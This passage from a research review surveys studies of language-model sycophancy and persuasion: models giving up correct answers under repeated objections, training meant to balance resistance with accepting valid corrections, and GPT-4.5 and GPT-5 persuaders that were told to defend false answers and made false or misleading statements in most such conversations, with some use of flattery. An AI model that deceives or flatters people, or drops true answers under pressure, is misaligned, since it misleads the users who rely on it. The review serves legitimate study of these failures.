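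| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.4% | 1.3% | 96.7% | 98.7% |

GPT-4o's 27.3% is a share of all the questions, including those it answered wrong at the start. It kept about 49% of its initially correct answers.

The gap between the last two columns measures how well a model tells good appeals from bad ones. It is 34 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 2 for Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted nearly every appeal. A test with only correct appeals would have ranked Llama first. Tan and colleagues also found that the newer open models they tested tended to be more sycophantic than their predecessors. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 89.7% of its right answers, compared with 67.8% for Qwen2-7B. On the truss problems, however, Google's newer models were less sycophantic than its older ones, so newer models aren't consistently better or worse.

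Tan and colleagues report a primacy effect, in which the first appeal has the most influence, but pressure can also take time to work. Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection to GPT-4o's correct medical answers for ten turns. When the objection was only "I disagree with your diagnosis", GPT-4o changed its answer at some point in 22.7% of cases, typically around turns four to six, but often changed back. When the objection named a wrong answer, GPT-4o changed less often, in 16.0% of cases, but rarely returned to the right answer. The DuET-PD persuader offers an argument from the start in most of its conversations, which may explain why its first turn has more influence.

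*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, compares scripted objections with objections from a model that adapts to the conversation. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave verdicts on difficult cases, such as whether a person or an AI had written a text. They then faced ten turns of objections.

| Persuader's approach | What happened to the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Repeats mild doubt, a counter-argument or a claim of expertise | Judges kept about 80%, with little change after the second turn |
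| Repeats that three independent reviewers disagree | Judges kept about 73% after one turn, and losses levelled off around the fourth |
| Writes a new objection each turn, based on the conversation | Judges kept about 80% after one turn but only about 50% after ten |

The adaptive persuader started no better than the weaker scripts but kept gaining. Variety alone doesn't explain this, because switching randomly among the scripted objections worked less well than repeating the claim about the reviewers. But the adaptive persuader also supplied fresh arguments, which most of the scripts lacked. To separate the effect of fresh arguments from the effect of responding to the judge, researchers could send each judge the objections the persuader had written for another judge with the same verdict. If those worked equally well, responding to the judge would have added nothing.

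Models also differ in how often they persuade a copy of themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its copy's verdict 70% of the time and the verdicts of other companies' models 47% of the time. Grok 4.1 with reasoning changed its copy's verdict 19% of the time and those of other companies' models 36% of the time.

Most of the changed verdicts moved away from the correct label, 56–63% of them under scripted pressure and 70% with the adaptive persuader. But on a yes-or-no question, a judge that is right 60% of the time and changes its mind at random will also make 60% of its changes in the wrong direction. The scripted figures may therefore mean only that pressure doesn't help judges find their mistakes. The higher figure for the adaptive persuader is harder to explain this way, because the judges and the questions were the same.

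### Does reasoning make models harder to sway?

Step-by-step reasoning gives a model a chance to check an objection before answering. In *Jagged Judges*, Grok 4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts with reasoning on and 65% with it off. Both versions of Gemini 3 also ran with reasoning on, and they and the reasoning version of Grok kept the largest shares of their verdicts among the nine judges. The GPT and Claude models, which ran without reasoning, kept between 42% and 70%. Only the two versions of Grok can be compared directly, though, and a verdict that a model keeps may be wrong. Reasoning could also help a model find better excuses for an answer it should drop.

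*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes how reasoning models respond to eight turns of pressure. Among models that were strong at reasoning, the most common failure was switching to the wrong final answer while the written reasoning stayed correct throughout. Counting changed answers can't distinguish this failure from one in which the reasoning also went wrong.

The two failures need different remedies. A model whose reasoning has gone wrong needs better ways to weigh arguments, but a model that reasons correctly and then gives the user's answer has already found the right one. The second pattern is also some evidence against the view that sycophancy is mostly a way of updating on new information, because nothing in the written reasoning supports the new answer. But written reasoning may not show everything that affects the answer.

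### Training models to yield at the right time

If training rewards a model only for resisting persuasion, it may learn to reject valid corrections too. Tan and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B both to resist and to accept persuasion, building on earlier persuasion-balanced training by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely. In some pairs the better reply refuted a misleading appeal, in others it accepted a correct one, and in a third set it answered correctly in the first place. Tan and colleagues report that this made the model more resistant to misinformation and more open to corrections, and that neither a cautionary prompt nor training only on resistance achieved both.

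Later results are less encouraging. Ma and colleagues trained four small open models on four sets of questions. Training one Llama model only to resist pressure reduced unsupported yielding by 32.9 percentage points on a fact-checking task, but it also reduced rational updating by about 50 points. Training for both goals helped, but in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two still didn't both improve. Before training, Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% of its right answers on average. After training to resist pressure, it yielded more on all four sets.

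The same training can also have very different effects on different models. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), GPT-4o mini resisted more than 90% of persuasion attempts on two sets of factual questions after fine-tuning, while Llama 3.3-70B, also fine-tuned, resisted fewer than half on the same sets. GPT-4o mini's high score doesn't show whether the model would still accept a correction.

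One possible reason for the trade-off is that yielding and updating depend on some of the same parts of the model. In each of two small models, Shapira and colleagues identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers searched for weights that supported updating from reliable sources, without using any examples of sycophancy, about a third of the weights they found were also among those they had identified for sycophancy.

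This is good evidence of a link in those two models, but the overlap was only a third, compared with 70–85% when the original search was repeated with different examples. Many of the weights therefore seem to matter more for one behaviour than the other, so training may be able to separate the two. For large commercial models, the only evidence is behavioural. Instructing them not to defer to users also made them less willing to follow trusted sources.

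### When a model persuader concedes

A persuader that meets a good objection can also admit that the other person is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed some of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually a model told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. The model was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

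The models changed tactics somewhat depending on people's starting positions. When people disagreed with the assigned answer, the models more often acknowledged the other person's view, used mathematics or cited an authority. When people already agreed, the models used more flattery. This passes the first test of adaptation, but the study didn't assign tactics at random, so it can't show whether they suited the person or made the models more persuasive.

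Sometimes the model conceded, meaning that it abandoned the answer it was supposed to defend.

| Type of conversation | How often the model conceded |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 4.0% |
| Model defends a true answer | 1 of 1,467 |
| Model defends a false answer | 8.0% |
| Model defends a false answer and the person initially disagrees | 11.0% |
| Model defends a false answer and the person initially agrees | 2.6% |

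When the person initially disagreed, the model persuaded them 71% of the time if it didn't concede and 8% of the time if it did. Conceding probably caused part of this difference, since a model that says "you're right" stops arguing for its position. But people with strong arguments are more likely to win a concession and also harder to persuade, so the figures don't show that the model would have persuaded 71% of the people it conceded to if it had held out.

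Conceding is honest when the target has given a good reason or the persuader already knows its claim is false, but weak when the claim is true and the target has only repeated an objection. By this standard, nearly all of the models' concessions favored the true answer. About a fifth came in the model's first message, before the person could have pressured it. In 14 of 119 cases, the model corrected someone who had already accepted the false answer.

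However, the models may mostly have conceded when a falsehood became too hard to defend, rather than out of a principle of honesty. They made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and how often they conceded depended heavily on the question. Nearly half of all concessions came on a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. The starter reaches half its day-10 size on day 9, but the model had to argue for day 5, and it conceded 54% of the time. Eleven of the 30 questions produced no concessions.

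Concessions also became more common over a session, from 0.8% in the first conversation to 9.0% in the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well as the accumulated text gets longer. If so, some of the concessions that seemed honest were lapses in following instructions. A model defending a true answer could lapse in the same way, though that almost never happened in this study.

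GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations, partly because the researchers had dropped the questions that produced the most concessions. But on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6% of the conversations in which it defended a falsehood. GPT-5 also made misleading statements in 84% of such conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 may simply be better at following instructions. If so, whoever writes the prompt could rely on it more to persuade, but it would be less honest with the person it talks to.

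These models almost never gave up a true answer they were told to defend, whereas the models in the sycophancy tests often gave up correct answers they had given themselves. An instruction to defend a position may therefore help a model resist pressure, but it also protects false positions. It might be better to tell the model to hold its position unless the other person gives a reason it can't rebut. Researchers could test this by having people object to true and false claims, with and without sound reasons.

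The count includes only complete reversals, so it leaves out cases where a persuader concedes a single point. If hospitals do charge patients for blood, the volunteer can agree with Dana about that and still explain why patients need donors. Jones and colleagues found that models were less successful when they acknowledged the other person's view, but this may be because the models did so mainly with people who disagreed. Telling a randomly chosen half of the persuaders to admit one real weakness in their case would show whether doing so makes them less persuasive.
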